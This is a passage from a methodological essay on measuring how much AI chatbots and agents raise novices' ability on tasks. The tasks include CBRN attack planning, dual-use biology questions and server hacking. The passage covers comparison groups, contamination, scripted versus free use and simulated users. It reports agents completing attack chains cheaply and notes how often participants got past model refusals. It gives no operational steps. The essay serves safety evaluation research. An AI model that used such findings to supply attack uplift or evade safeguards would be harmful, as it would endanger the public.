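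The published studies contain similar contrasts. In the study of biology benchmarks, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores, but often did worse than the models working alone. The comparison with experts is the weakest of the three, because the experts weren't a randomised arm and had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

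*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) asked people with limited training to plan chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks on paper. Plans made with a language model sometimes earned ratings equivalent to expert instruction, but the study confirmed a material gain over an ordinary search engine only for radiological plans. A developer that used only the expert standard might have been alarmed about all four types of attack.

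Gupta and colleagues also had one group make a plan without the model on the first day and revise it with the model on the second. They compared each revised plan with the same person's first draft, but no group revised its plans without the model, so some of the improvement may have come from the second day's work. A group that spent the second day with only a search engine would have separated the effect of the model from the effect of the extra day.

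Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that evaluators should define uplift based on an explicit risk model, which describes who might do harm and with what resources. This is a sensible way to choose the comparison group. If the concern is a person working alone with a laptop, the comparison should be a similar person with a laptop but no chatbot, and if it is a group that already employs a virologist, the comparison group should have one too.

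The comparison group also changes over time if a developer compares each new model only with the previous one. If each release adds 4 points, every comparison will show a small gain, even though five releases add 20 points in total. One interviewee called this a "boiling frog" problem. Including a fixed reference group alongside the current comparison group would show the cumulative gain, but it requires another study arm.

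The interface should also be the same for both groups. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends giving the comparison group an identical screen with the AI features disabled. Otherwise the measured benefit of the AI would include the effect of other differences, such as a better layout for taking notes.

### Shared advice and shared equipment

Spillover happens when one person's treatment affects someone else's result. If students with the chatbot share enough tips to raise the comparison group's average by 3 points, a true gain of 10 points is measured as 7. Sharing prompts within the chatbot group increases the measured gain, because it makes the chatbot more useful than it would be to someone working alone.

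Keeping the arms apart reduces this, and Active Site put them in separate rooms, but that creates a different risk. McCaslin and colleagues note that in a shared laboratory, one participant can contaminate a hood (a ventilated workspace) and spoil the next user's samples. If each arm has its own room, the accident harms only one arm and can look like an effect of the AI. Having the arms swap rooms partway through, or using several rooms per arm, would make that mistake less likely.

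Where people are bound to talk, as in a class or an office, a team can randomise whole groups. Nobody then sits beside someone from the other arm, and the estimand becomes the effect of giving a whole class the AI, shared tips included. The price is precision. With groups of *m* people, the variance of the estimate is multiplied by:

> 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

Here ρ is the share of the total variance that lies between groups. With six classes of 25 and a ρ of 0.1, the multiplier is 3.4, so 150 students provide about as much information as 44 unrelated ones.

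### Keeping AI out of the comparison group

People in an internet-only arm can get AI help more easily than the comparison group in most drug trials can get the drug. They can open a chatbot on the way home, or see an AI-written summary at the top of a search page without looking for one.

Active Site supplied its own laptops and phones, and blocked chatbots and AI search summaries on the devices and the network. It also blocked email and messaging, made forums read-only and banned participants from studying the tasks at home. The biology benchmark study had participants use Google's "Web" tab, which leaves out AI summaries, and logged all use of the models on its platform. It couldn't rule out use elsewhere, but argued that most participants on the written tasks had little reason to cheat because they were staff paid by the hour with no performance bonus. But real attackers are highly motivated,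 and using bonuses to give participants similar motivation also makes cheating more tempting.

Blocking AI summaries makes the comparison cleaner but less realistic. McCaslin and colleagues mention that Anthropic described its comparison group as having "2023 level online resources", but the internet of 2023 no longer exists, and no firewall can remove every page that a model wrote. If a team wants to know what a chatbot adds to the internet people use now, it should leave the summaries on and treat them as part of the comparison condition.

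Teams can also ask participants whether they used AI. Some interviewees suggested an amnesty after the study, so that participants can admit to it without penalty. In Active Site's exit survey, 65 of the 76 people in the internet-only arm said they had never used AI during the study, two said they had used it once, two said occasionally, and seven didn't answer. More than four may well have used it, since people don't always admit to breaking rules.

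Excluding participants who admit to cheating brings back the problem with per-protocol analysis. They may be the most determined, and removing them weakens only the comparison arm. Hong and colleagues kept all four in the main analysis and found in a separate analysis that excluding them didn't change the conclusions.

### How contamination shrinks the estimate

Contamination dilutes the effect in a predictable way:

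> observed effect = true effect × (share using AI in the AI arm − share using AI in the comparison arm)

Suppose using the AI adds 20 points to a person's score, and 90% of the AI arm and 40% of the comparison arm use it. Average scores rise by 18 points in the AI arm and 8 in the comparison arm, so the trial finds a difference of 10 points, half the true effect. If only 5% of the comparison arm had used the AI, the trial would have found a difference of 17. Two teams could get these results from the same model and similar people, and readers might conclude that the finding had failed to replicate. The trial with 40% use in the comparison arm would also need nearly three times as many participants as the other to have the same statistical power.

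The correction for unopened chatbots works here too: dividing the observed effect by the difference in use recovers the 20 points. But it widens the confidence interval by the same factor, so it can't restore the lost power. It also depends on several assumptions:

- Assignment affects results only through use of the AI, with no spillover or expectancy effect.
- The comparison group's AI is as good as the AI arm's, and people use it as much. Glancing at a search summary isn't equivalent to an afternoon with a chatbot.
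- The team knows how many people used AI. If 40% of the comparison group did but only 10% admit it, the corrected estimate is 12.5 points instead of 20.
- Nobody uses AI only because they were told not to. If the benefit varies between people, the corrected figure then describes those whose use depended on their assignment.

In Active Site's trial, 75 of the 77 people in the AI arm used the models, and four people in the internet-only arm admitted using AI. The shares who used AI therefore differed by 0.92, or by 0.83 if the seven people in the internet-only arm who gave no answer also used it. Adjusting for this by dividing by 0.83 raises the upper end of the confidence interval for the core tasks from 6.9 percentage points to about 8.3, still far below the planned 21.6. About two thirds of the internet-only arm would have had to use AI for contamination to shrink a gain of 21.6 points to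 6.9.

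## Scripted and free interaction

People in the AI arm have different conversations with the model, even when the model is frozen and the comparison group is clean. One student in the server study pastes in an error message and asks what it means, while another types "how do I hack this?" and gives up at the first refusal. Researchers can remove much of this variation with scripted interaction, where they fix some or all of what participants may say to the model. In free interaction, participants use the model as they choose. Scripted results are easier to repeat, but they may not accurately predict what people achieve on their own.

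### From fixed transcripts to free use

Researchers can control the conversation to different degrees, and each degree suits a different question. From most to least controlled, the main designs are:

| Design | Held constant | Varies | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating fixed transcripts | The whole conversation | The readers | How do people judge this text? |
| Fixed prompts | What the person asks | The model's replies and what people do with them | How good is the help if someone asks in this way? |
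| A menu of prompts | The questions on offer | Which ones people pick, and in what order | Can people recognise a useful question? |
| Limited turns | The number of messages | What people write in them | What can people get from a short exchange? |
| Free use after training | The model, the task and a minimum of skill | Strategy and persistence | What can trained users do? |
| Free use without training | The model and the task | All of that, plus skill with AI | What would people like these do with the AI today? |

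Fixed prompts let researchers separate the model's inconsistency from the user's. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), researchers sent the user's message from each test to the same chatbot two more times, so any change in the advice had to come from the chatbot.

People can learn how to attack a server from a menu of five sensible questions about it, so those with the menu may do better for reasons unrelated to the model. The comparison group should see the same list. Limiting the number of turns gives everyone a similar amount of help, but it cuts off people who would have recovered from a bad start.

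Researchers can also structure the AI's side of the conversation. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes a trial offered to 5,960 US adults. Participants used either a chatbot with minimal instructions or one of two agents that followed set steps to prepare them for a doctor's appointment. Clinicians rated the agents' conversations as more comprehensive and similarly safe, and people who used the agents were more likely to feel prepared. Participants could still type what they liked, but a useful conversation depended less on their knowing what to ask. All three groups used AI, so the trial can't show how much better prepared they were than people without it.

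### Bias and variance

A script reduces the variance of a study's estimate, but it can also introduce bias, which is the gap between the true value and the average estimate over many repeats of the study. The error in any one study is the bias plus a chance error. Squaring that sum gives the squared bias, the squared chance error and twice their product. The product averages out to zero over many repeats, because chance errors average zero, which leaves:

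> mean squared error = bias² + variance

Suppose the true average gain in the server study is 10 points when students use a chatbot in their own way. One team supplies expertly written prompts and finds an average gain of 18 points, with a standard error of 2. A second team lets students write their own prompts and finds an average gain of 10 points, with a standard error of 5.

| Study | Bias | Standard error | Mean squared error | Typical error (square root) |
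|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted | 8 | 2 | 64 + 4 = 68 | 8.2 points |
| Free | 0 | 5 | 0 + 25 = 25 | 5.0 points |

The free study's estimate is usually closer to the true gain in real use, even though it is much noisier. The scripted study's 95% confidence interval would contain the true gain only about 2% of the time.

Yet the scripted study would replicate better. Two scripted studies would typically differ by about 3 points, and two free studies by about 7. A reader who judged the studies only by how well they agreed would wrongly trust the scripted pair. Pooling a scripted study with a free one doesn't help either, because the usual method weights each study by its precision. It would give the scripted study 86% of the weight and produce a combined estimate that is 7 points too high.

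The ranking reverses in some circumstances:

- **The script is more realistic.** If its bias is below 4.6 points, the square root of 25 − 4, the scripted study is closer to the truth.
- **The free study is noisier.** With a standard error above 8.2, it does worse than the scripted one.
- **Both studies are small.** Recruiting fewer people raises the variance but leaves the bias alone. With less than about a third of the original number of participants in each study, the scripted study wins.
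- **The question is about the model.** If a developer wants to know what expert prompts can get out of a new release, 18 points is the right answer and the scripted study has no bias at all.

A study that lets participants interact freely with the model can still be biased. Participants may be less motivated than real users or have less time. A team worried about determined attackers might also find expert prompts more realistic than a novice's first attempts.

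### How large the bias can be

Researchers can measure the bias from scripting by running both scripted and free studies on the same task. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) compared people in the UK who read a 200-word persuasive message written by an AI with others who held a conversation with it. The conversation changed opinions by 2.94 percentage points more than the message with GPT-4o (41% more persuasive) and by 3.60 points more with GPT-4.5 (52% more persuasive). So the message moved people by about 7 points, and the conversation by about 10. Some of the difference may come from spending longer on the topic.

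Scripts can also make AI look more useful than it is. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) compared models working alone with people using the same models on 396 multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning. A model working alone is the extreme case of a fixed prompt, because no person reads the reply. In the main study, 650 online workers had to send the chatbot at least one message but could otherwise use it as they liked.

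The size of the error depended on the script. When the researchers made the models answer with a single letter, as many benchmarks do, the models' accuracy differed from that of people using them by an average of 21 percentage points. When they instead pasted in the question and let the models answer freely, which is more realistic and takes almost no extra effort, the difference fell to 10 points.

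In this study, the bias differed between the two models, so it did not cancel out when they were compared. GPT-4o was 25 points more accurate than Llama-3.1-8B when both worked alone. Its lead shrank to 9 points when the models worked with people, and to 5 when people had to try each question themselves first. Chang and colleagues suggest that people lowered accuracy by leaving information out of their prompts, but also caught some of the models' mistakes, and Llama made more of them.

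Asking people to answer before they use the chatbot involves a similar trade-off. It records the same person's answer with and without AI, which makes the estimate more precise, but it may change how they then use the chatbot. Chang and colleagues suspected this, so they kept versions with and without this step.

### Members of the public seeking medical advice

The largest gap between a model's score and its users' comes from a randomised trial of medical advice. *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) describes how 1,298 people in the UK worked through scenarios written by doctors, such as a young man who develops a severe headache after a night out. They had to say what might be wrong and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+,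 or to a control group that used whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine.

| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

These figures come from Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots*, which carries the journal's news release. The people with chatbots did no better than the control group on either measure, and they did worse at identifying conditions (about 35% compared with more than 40%). Adam Mahdi, one of the researchers, called that difference statistically meaningful in Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*.

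A team could have tested the models alone every week and found each time that they identified the condition in about 95% of cases. That result is highly replicable, but as a prediction of how many people would identify the condition, it would have been 60 percentage points too high. For choosing an action, testing the models alone would have given a prediction that was off by only 12 points, so one correction factor wouldn't have fixed both.

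The researchers read 30 of the conversations to see what had gone wrong. People often gave the models incomplete or incorrect information, and the models sometimes gave misleading answers. Bean and colleagues add that people struggled to tell good suggestions from bad ones in the same reply. Thirty conversations are too few to show how much each problem contributed.

Wording may have mattered too. Two participants described symptoms of the same kind of bleeding around the brain to GPT-4o. One reported suddenly developing the worst headache ever, and the model told them to get help immediately. The other called it a terrible headache, and the model suggested resting in a dark room. Models can answer the same message differently, however, so the difference may have been due to chance. Resending each message many times, as in the psychiatric study, would show how much of the difference was due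 to chance.

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the difference between a tidy written case and what a patient actually types the "preformulation gap". Doctors close this gap by taking a history. In an older outpatient study that the paper cites, doctors' diagnoses based on the referral letter and the history matched the final diagnosis for 66 of 80 patients. A model tested on a complete case doesn't have to take a history.

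Experts don't necessarily benefit from using a model either. *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024) summarises a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, which found no clear evidence that 50 physicians reasoned about diagnoses better with a model than with their usual resources, although the model did well alone. With so few physicians, the trial could have missed a moderate benefit.

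Bean and colleagues tested models from late 2024, and participants were acting out someone else's illness. Newer models may ask better questions.

### Novices answering biology questions

Scale AI, a company that produces training data and evaluations, and SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, found a large benefit from free use in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. They studied two groups of biology novices:

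- **Ten people mostly from the arts and social sciences.** Over two months, they worked on 206 questions from six benchmarks. They alternated between having AI models and having only the internet.
- **Forty-seven people with science or engineering backgrounds who could program.** The researchers randomly assigned each to one condition, usually for a single long coding or design task.

Time limits ran from 90 minutes to 13 hours. People in the AI condition could use several leading models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and compare their answers. Some had experience testing or prompting models, so not all were typical beginners.

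The paper's headline claim is that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The paper labels the interval as an odds ratio, and its other figures suggest that 4.16 is one too. Adjusted accuracy rose about 3.4-fold, from about 5% to just over 17%. That is still a large effect, and people with models did better on seven of the eight benchmarks.

On the remaining benchmark, a long virology design task, people with models scored 0.534 and people without them scored 0.582. The researchers gave both groups the key scientific paper, which probably removed much of the AI's advantage. They also accidentally left a required section out of participants' instructions, so human and model scores on this task aren't strictly comparable.

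The ten people who alternated answered 206 questions, but these provide less evidence than 206 questions from 206 people would. If the AI's benefit varied between people with a standard deviation of 10 points, a sample of ten would have a standard error of at least 3.2 points, however many questions each person answered. Alternating is also not random assignment, and carryover from the questions with AI to those without it would probably make the benefit look smaller.

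Models working alone often did better than novices who used them:

| Benchmark | Novices with models | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 0.253 | 0.492 |
| LAB-Bench | 0.422 | 0.605 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 0.413 | 0.411 (average model) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.278 | 0.107 (average), 0.211 (best) |

The researchers conclude that participants weren't using the models as well as they could. They suggest that people add the most on open-ended questions, such as those in Humanity's Last Exam. That exception is doubtful, because some participants found questions from that benchmark posted in full online, and the team stopped collecting data on it early. The average also includes weak models that a sensible user would have ignored.

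In both this study and the trial by Bean and colleagues, people scored below the models they were using, but only the biology novices did better than their comparison group. One likely reason is that the novices had a complete written question to give the model and hours to work on it, while a person describing symptoms must first work out which ones matter.

For a question about misuse, the higher of the two scores may be more relevant, because someone who copies a model's answers unchanged will score about as well as the model does alone. But copying only works when a complete question already exists, and a person planning a real project has to come up with the questions themselves.

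### What the person's part measures

As AI systems do more of the work, uplift studies increasingly measure how people delegate it rather than what they know. Tang and colleagues' live hacking contest shows this in detail through 2,299 recorded messages from 38 of its 41 participants.

Before the contest, 80% of participants said they would work with the AI by trial and error. In practice, the most common approach was to paste in the whole challenge with an instruction like "solve this". When the assistant suggested a command, people typically returned the output 23 seconds later, and they rejected fewer than 1% of its suggestions. An expert who read some of the logs thought that people were mainly passing commands and output between the AI and the computer.

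People with more AI experience still did better, succeeding in 62% of the tasks they brought to the assistant, compared with 27% for those with little. Some weaker participants kept resubmitting the same challenge in the hope of a better answer, which worked only 13% of the time. Tang and colleagues treat this as a poor strategy, and it probably is, but the success rate may also be low because people resorted to it on the hardest challenges.

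The team also ran autonomous agents on the same 17 new challenges, using the same Claude models as the participants. The best agent scored 4,900 of 7,700 points in about four hours, for about $95, and would have come second among the human teams. Tang and colleagues conclude that poor prompting was the main thing holding people back. The evidence is consistent with this, but the agents could also run commands themselves and had up to three attempts at each challenge. The score of 4,900 was also the best from 12 combinations of agent and model, the weakest of which scored 300.

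After the contest, the best agent's developers retried the five challenges it had failed, with a person giving occasional hints. They solved two more, for a total of 5,700 points, enough for first place. In one case, the person noticed that the agent was wasting effort on a program that couldn't run without a display, and told it to examine the code instead. The result shows that a few expert hints can be valuable, but it isn't an estimate of what an ordinary participant would add, because the developers already knew where the agent had failed.

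RAND's retest reduced the human role further. Almost nobody in the original trial had completed the harder attack chains, even with 2025 chatbots and eight hours. In the retest, published in June 2026, Sperisen and colleagues gave the same challenges to Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agents solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers put no meaningful security knowledge in their prompts and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

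The retest is strong evidence of what agents can do, but it isn't a replication of the trial, because the model, the interface and the users all changed and there was no comparison group. In at least one case, a model also built on progress that a different model had left on the target. Sperisen and colleagues infer that anyone who can install Claude Code could now do the same, which is plausible, but nobody tested it on novices.

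A trial with novices would now measure something quite simple:

> success rate with the agent ≈ share of people who get it running × the agent's success rate

If 80% of novices got the agent running and it then succeeded 95% of the time, 76% would complete the challenge. Participants' security skill would hardly matter in the AI arm, and much of the remaining variation would come from the agent's randomness. The team would learn more from extra challenges and repeated agent runs than from extra participants. The result might also soon be out of date, because it would depend almost entirely on one version of one agent.

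Reports therefore need to state how much the person did. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (Xi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) sorts entries to a hacking competition into three levels: a person directing a model, an autonomous agent, and a hybrid of the two. In the 2025 competition, autonomous and hybrid entries completed more of the challenges that required repeated testing and use of tools. Teams chose their own level, and the rules gave bonus credit for autonomous approaches, so the gap may partly reflect differences between the teams that chose each level. An uplift study could assign people to these levels at random.

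### Combining scripted and free use

A team can include a scripted arm, a free arm and an arm without AI in the same trial. In the server study, the scripted arm might average 58 points, the free arm 50 and the arm without AI 40. The AI would then add 18 points with expert prompts and 10 with the students' own prompts, so students would lose 8 points by not knowing what to ask.

This design also helps explain a failed replication. Suppose a second team finds a gain of 4 points in the free arm instead of 10. If the scripted arm still gains 18, the model is probably giving the same help as before, and the students or their instructions have changed. If the scripted gain has fallen too, the team should first check for a changed model or a new filter.

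Measuring the 8-point loss precisely takes a large sample. With the standard errors from the earlier example, a comparison between a scripted and a free study would detect it only about a third of the time. Measuring the loss once and subtracting it from scripted results for later models may also give wrong estimates, because the loss in *ChatBench* was much larger for GPT-4o than for Llama.

If a scripted arm is too expensive, a team can let everyone use the model freely and record every message. The team can then use the logs to rule out simple explanations for a disappointing result. In Active Site's laboratory trial, people in the AI arm sent an average of 23 prompts a day and 60% uploaded images, so the weak primary result wasn't due to people ignoring the models. On the DNA task, Hong and colleagues found that the models often produced incorrect sequences. People with AI requested their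 first materials for that task sooner than the internet-only arm did, but were no more likely to request the right ones.

Recording messages also makes it easier to check how people got their results. In the competition that Xi and colleagues organised, teams earned points for a correct answer only if they submitted conversation logs or agent records showing how they reached it. An uplift study could use the same kind of evidence to confirm which arm each participant actually worked in.

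Someone has to code logs before they can be used as data, which means sorting messages into categories such as "delegates the whole task". This coding can be unreliable. In Tang and colleagues' study, one person did all the coding over 170 hours, then recoded 50 logs three weeks later without seeing the earlier labels. The agreement score was 0.74, which is reasonable, but it only measures whether the coder was consistent. A second coder would have shown whether another person saw the same patterns.

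The Scale AI and SecureBio team used language models to code participants' written responses. The models labeled 25% of cases with AI as showing signs of an AI refusing a request, but also 22% of cases without AI. Some responses in the cases without AI may refer to earlier sessions, but many of the labels are probably wrong. This weakens the paper's claim that 89.6% of participants had no difficulty getting past safeguards, because that figure comes from the same kind of coding. It also counts anyone who didn't mention a difficulty as not having had one.

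Patterns in the logs don't show what caused success. People who write detailed prompts may do better because they understand the task, in which case teaching others to write such prompts would help little. A team could test this by giving prompting advice to a randomly chosen group of participants.

Saved messages can also make a script more realistic. A team can send participants' opening messages to a new model and grade the replies. These messages are as vague and incomplete as the ones people send in real use, so the bias should be smaller than with prompts written by an expert. However, the method covers only the first exchange.

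## Simulated users in place of people

Researchers use simulated users to test more than a model's first reply without recruiting anyone. A simulated user is a language model that plays the human's part in a conversation with the system under test. This goes further than giving participants a script, because it replaces them entirely.

### How a simulated user works

Researchers usually give the simulator four things. In the server study they might be:

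| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Goal | Find the planted flaw in the practice server |
| Persona | A computer-science student who can program but has no security training |
| Rule for revealing information | Give the server's software version only if the chatbot asks for it |
| Stopping rule | Stop after finding the flaw, or after 30 messages |

The simulator writes an opening message, then responds to each of the chatbot's replies until the stopping rule ends the conversation. Chang and colleagues built a simple version from their *ChatBench* data. They used one prompt to get the user's first message, and a second, containing the conversation so far, to get either another message or a final answer.

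*KnowSim* (Lee, Jin and colleagues, 2026) also keeps a record of what the simulated user knows. The record lists the concepts needed to understand an answer and rates the user's grasp of each. A good explanation raises the rating by one step, unless the user lacks the background or has too much to take in at once. The conversation ends when the user has mastered the material, when progress has stalled for five turns, or after 15 turns.

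Simulated users can make results easier to repeat. Simulated students don't drop out, improve with practice between studies or use another chatbot outside the study. A team can also keep the simulator fixed while changing the model under test, as *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) does. *Automatic Interactive Evaluation for Large Language Models with State Aware Patient Simulator* (2024) reported that a simulated patient produced steadier scores than people acting as patients.

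Simulated users' consistency is an advantage only if real users are equally consistent. *The Average Patient* (2026) found that simulated psychiatric patients varied 1.5 to 11 times less than real respondents with the same total score. Better prompts and larger models reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. A team that planned a trial from simulated scores could therefore recruit too few people. If simulated students in the server study had a person SD of 10 when real students had one of 20, the team would recruit about half as many people as it needed.

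### Thirty-one simulators and 451 people

The largest direct test used τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles customer-service requests, such as changing a flight or returning an order. The customer is normally simulated. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people in the United States play the customers in all 165 tasks, and ran 31 simulators on the same tasks with the same agent. Three separate groups of people covered every task, so the team could measure how much the groups differed.

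The team combined six measures into an index from 0 to 100. The best simulator scored 76.0, while the groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. The components tell a more mixed story:

| Measure | People compared with other people | Best of 16 simulators, chosen separately for each measure |
|---|---|---|
| Writing style | 87.4 | 60.8 |
| How they give information | 97.9 | 88.9 |
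| How they ask and clarify | 88.0 | 83.1 |
| Reactions to errors | 93.5 | 88.1 |
| Ratings of the agent | 97.4 | 78.3 |
| Average gap in the agent's success rate | 8.1 points | 9.6 points |

Lower is better only in the last row. The simulators wrote very differently from people. GPT-4o wrote three words or fewer in 1% of its messages, compared with 29% for people, and used a polite phrase in 49%, compared with 15%. But it also had the smallest gap in success rates, which matters more than style for an uplift study. That gap was nearly as small as the gap between two groups of people.

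However, GPT-4o's overall score of 71.2 was unremarkable, so nobody could have picked it in advance. People got a successful outcome from the agent 63.6% of the time. Most general-purpose simulators produced a higher success rate, and the highest with any simulator was 77.8%. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode", in which simulated customers volunteer information and rarely push back.

Telling the simulator to act more like a person didn't fix this. In a small test on 50 tasks, the team told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty and show frustration. It became less polite, as intended, but expressed uncertainty roughly twice as often as people did. Its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the gap in success rates grew from 18 points to 29.

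### Errors that depend on the task and the speaker

An average can hide large errors in opposite directions. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) chose 18 retail tasks from τ-bench after running each five times with a simulated customer. They chose three tasks for each possible number of successes, from zero to five, so the simulated success rate averaged 50%. People in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria then did four tasks each with the same agent, GPT-4o.

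The agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with US participants, which is close to 50%. But its success rate with people was 30.8% on tasks where it had never succeeded with the simulator, and only 39.0% on tasks where it had succeeded with the simulator 60% of the time.

Part of the first gap probably comes from how the team chose the tasks. If an agent's true success rate on a task is 20% with the simulator, it will still fail all five runs about a third of the time, so some of the "impossible" tasks were only hard. The second gap is better evidence because the agent averaged about 68% over all the retail tasks with this simulator, so chance in the selection should have made tasks at the 60% level look slightly harder than they were, not easier.

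The simulator also represented some people better than others. The calibration error below is the average gap between simulated and human success rates across the six difficulty levels.

| Participants | Success with people | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 points |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 points |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
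| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

All groups drew on the same tasks, so the selection problem can't explain the difference between the two US groups. Dialect may not be the only cause, though, because the team recruited White speakers of the first dialect and Black speakers of the second. The difference in success remained after the team adjusted for age, education and experience with AI. Differences between the countries were not statistically significant.

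### Simulators that break their own instructions

A simulator can also fail to play the role it was given. In *UserProxyBench* (September 2026), Jain and Sandhu tested seven simulators on 375 customer-service tasks, always with GPT-5.5 as the agent. They checked each conversation against the simulator's private instructions, which included a rule not to give specific information until the agent asked.

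In 24.4% of the runs where the agent succeeded, the simulator had broken at least one instruction. The most common violation was giving information too early. One simulated telephone customer opened with a name and number that the agent was supposed to ask for. Giving information early barely changed how often the agent succeeded, so a team that looked only at success rates would miss it. But it left the agent with less to do, and in successful runs the agent made about one fewer tool call on average.

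The agent's average task score also varied with the simulator, from 0.64 to 0.80 out of 1. A reader who saw those two scores in separate reports would probably conclude that one agent was better.

The 24.4% may be too low. A language model wrote the criteria and graded the conversations, and one author checked a small sample. A mechanical check of the telecom tasks found 54 runs in which the simulator had skipped a required action, and the grader had passed 23 of them on every criterion. Jain and Sandhu also stress that a simulator can follow its instructions and still be unrealistic. A simulated customer could obey every rule but be more patient than a real one.

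### Simulated reliance on AI answers

Whether AI helps someone depends partly on when they trust it. An earlier experiment called Rel-A.I. showed 50 people the start of an AI's answer, worded with high, moderate or low certainty, and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up themselves. It reported 15 reliance rates, one for each level of certainty in each of five subjects.

In *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (October 2026), Wang and Hu tested whether language models would reproduce those rates. Because nobody had repeated the experiment, they calculated the errors expected from a second sample of 50 people and compared the models' errors with those.

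| Prediction | Average error in reliance rates | Average error in differences between subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Best simulator | 22.5 points | 8.3 points |
| Fresh human sample (calculated) | 2.5 points | 3.5 points |
| Assuming the subject makes no difference | – | 4.6 points |

The best simulator predicted differences between subjects less accurately than simply assuming there were none. Adding varied personas to another model cut its error in predicting reliance rates from 37.8 points to 20.0, but raised its error in predicting the differences between subjects from 10.3 to 17.2.

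The audit tested only open models with up to 72 billion parameters, so the strongest current models may not make these errors. Wang and Hu also had only totals for the human participants, and had to guess which certainty phrase went with which question. Still, the 20-point gap between the best simulator and a fresh human sample is far too large to be explained by the small size of the original experiment.

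### Repeatable results that are wrong about people

Suppose real students in the server study average 50 points with the chatbot and simulated students average 62. Ten teams could each run the simulator 10,000 times and all report 62 with tiny confidence intervals, but they would have replicated a finding only about simulated students.

Using several simulators doesn't solve this if they share a bias. Zerhoudi (2026), in *Wrong Together*, had six language models answer 60 survey questions as residents of 12 countries and compared the results with real surveys. The models shared 58% of the variance in their errors. Disagreement between them was a useful warning, but they could also agree because all six were wrong in the same way. Survey answers are simpler than long conversations, so the 58% may not apply to conversations, but models trained on similar text could easily share misconceptions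 about novices too.

### The case for simulators

Researchers who have documented these failures still see uses for simulators. Zhou and colleagues recommend them for fast, repeatable experiments and for broad comparisons of models. People would then complete a smaller set of tasks to check the main conclusions. They reason that an error that affects every model equally won't change which one comes first.

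There is some evidence that simulated users can help compare systems. *Do LLMs Triage Like Clinicians?* (2025) tested models that refer patients to hospital departments and found that replacing one simulated patient with another left the performance trends largely unchanged. Lee and colleagues compared their simulator with 705 human sessions. When people showed a clear difference between two chatbots or teaching styles, the simulator's results favored the same one 73–74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The simulator did best for novices. This is accurate enough to narrow 20 candidate prompts down to five, but not to choose between the last two.

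Comparisons don't remove all of the error, however. In Zerhoudi's data, 65% of the shared error was the same in every country, so comparing two countries cancelled it. But other errors remained, and the average error fell only from about 20 points to 17.

Simulated users can also be a poor filter for early screening, because they can let through most of the bad ideas along with most of the good ones. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of 156 experiments in which language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects. Depending on the model, they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that hadn't been significant in people.

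The defence is weakest for the central comparison in an uplift study, between people with AI and people without it. The simulator is a language model, so a simulated student in the internet-only arm already has much of the knowledge that the chatbot would supply. The simulator's error is therefore unlikely to be equal in both arms. Chang and colleagues' untuned simulator couldn't reproduce people's mistakes and greatly overestimated their accuracy. Across questions, its results correlated with those of real users at about 0.4. The correlation was higher when the researchers gave the model the question with no simulated user (0.49 for GPT-4o and 0.61 for Llama). Training the simulator on real conversations raised its correlation to 0.63 and 0.65 on new questions.

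Uplift researchers can use simulated users to compare chatbots or find faults in a task before a trial, but they need people for the arm without AI. They also need people for physical tasks, such as growing cells, which simulated users can't do.

### Calibrating a simulator on real people

A team can correct a simulator's bias by having people do some of the same tasks. Hullman and colleagues distinguish this from showing that a simulator matched people in one study and then trusting it in the next, which gives no statistical guarantee. The simplest correction is:

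> corrected average = simulated average on all tasks + (human average − simulated average on the tasks people did)

Suppose a team simulates the server study on 100 servers and has people attempt 20 of them, chosen at random:

| | Simulated, all 100 | Simulated, the 20 | People, the 20 | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With AI | 62 | 64 | 52 | 50 |
| Without AI | 55 | 56 | 41 | 40 |
| Gain | 7 | 8 | 11 | 10 |

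The simulator overestimated scores by 12 points with the AI and 15 without it. If the team had measured only the error with the AI and subtracted 12 points from both arms, it would still have reported a gain of 7 points. The team has to calibrate each arm separately.

A full procedure might look like this:

1. Specify the estimand and the largest acceptable error before collecting human data.
2. Freeze the simulator's model version, prompts, settings and stopping rule.
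3. Choose the human tasks at random within each level of difficulty, and recruit people from every group the conclusion will cover.
4. Use some of the human data to tune the simulator and estimate the correction. Keep other people and tasks for testing it. Wang and Hu warn that fitting and scoring a correction on the same data doesn't show how it will do on new data.
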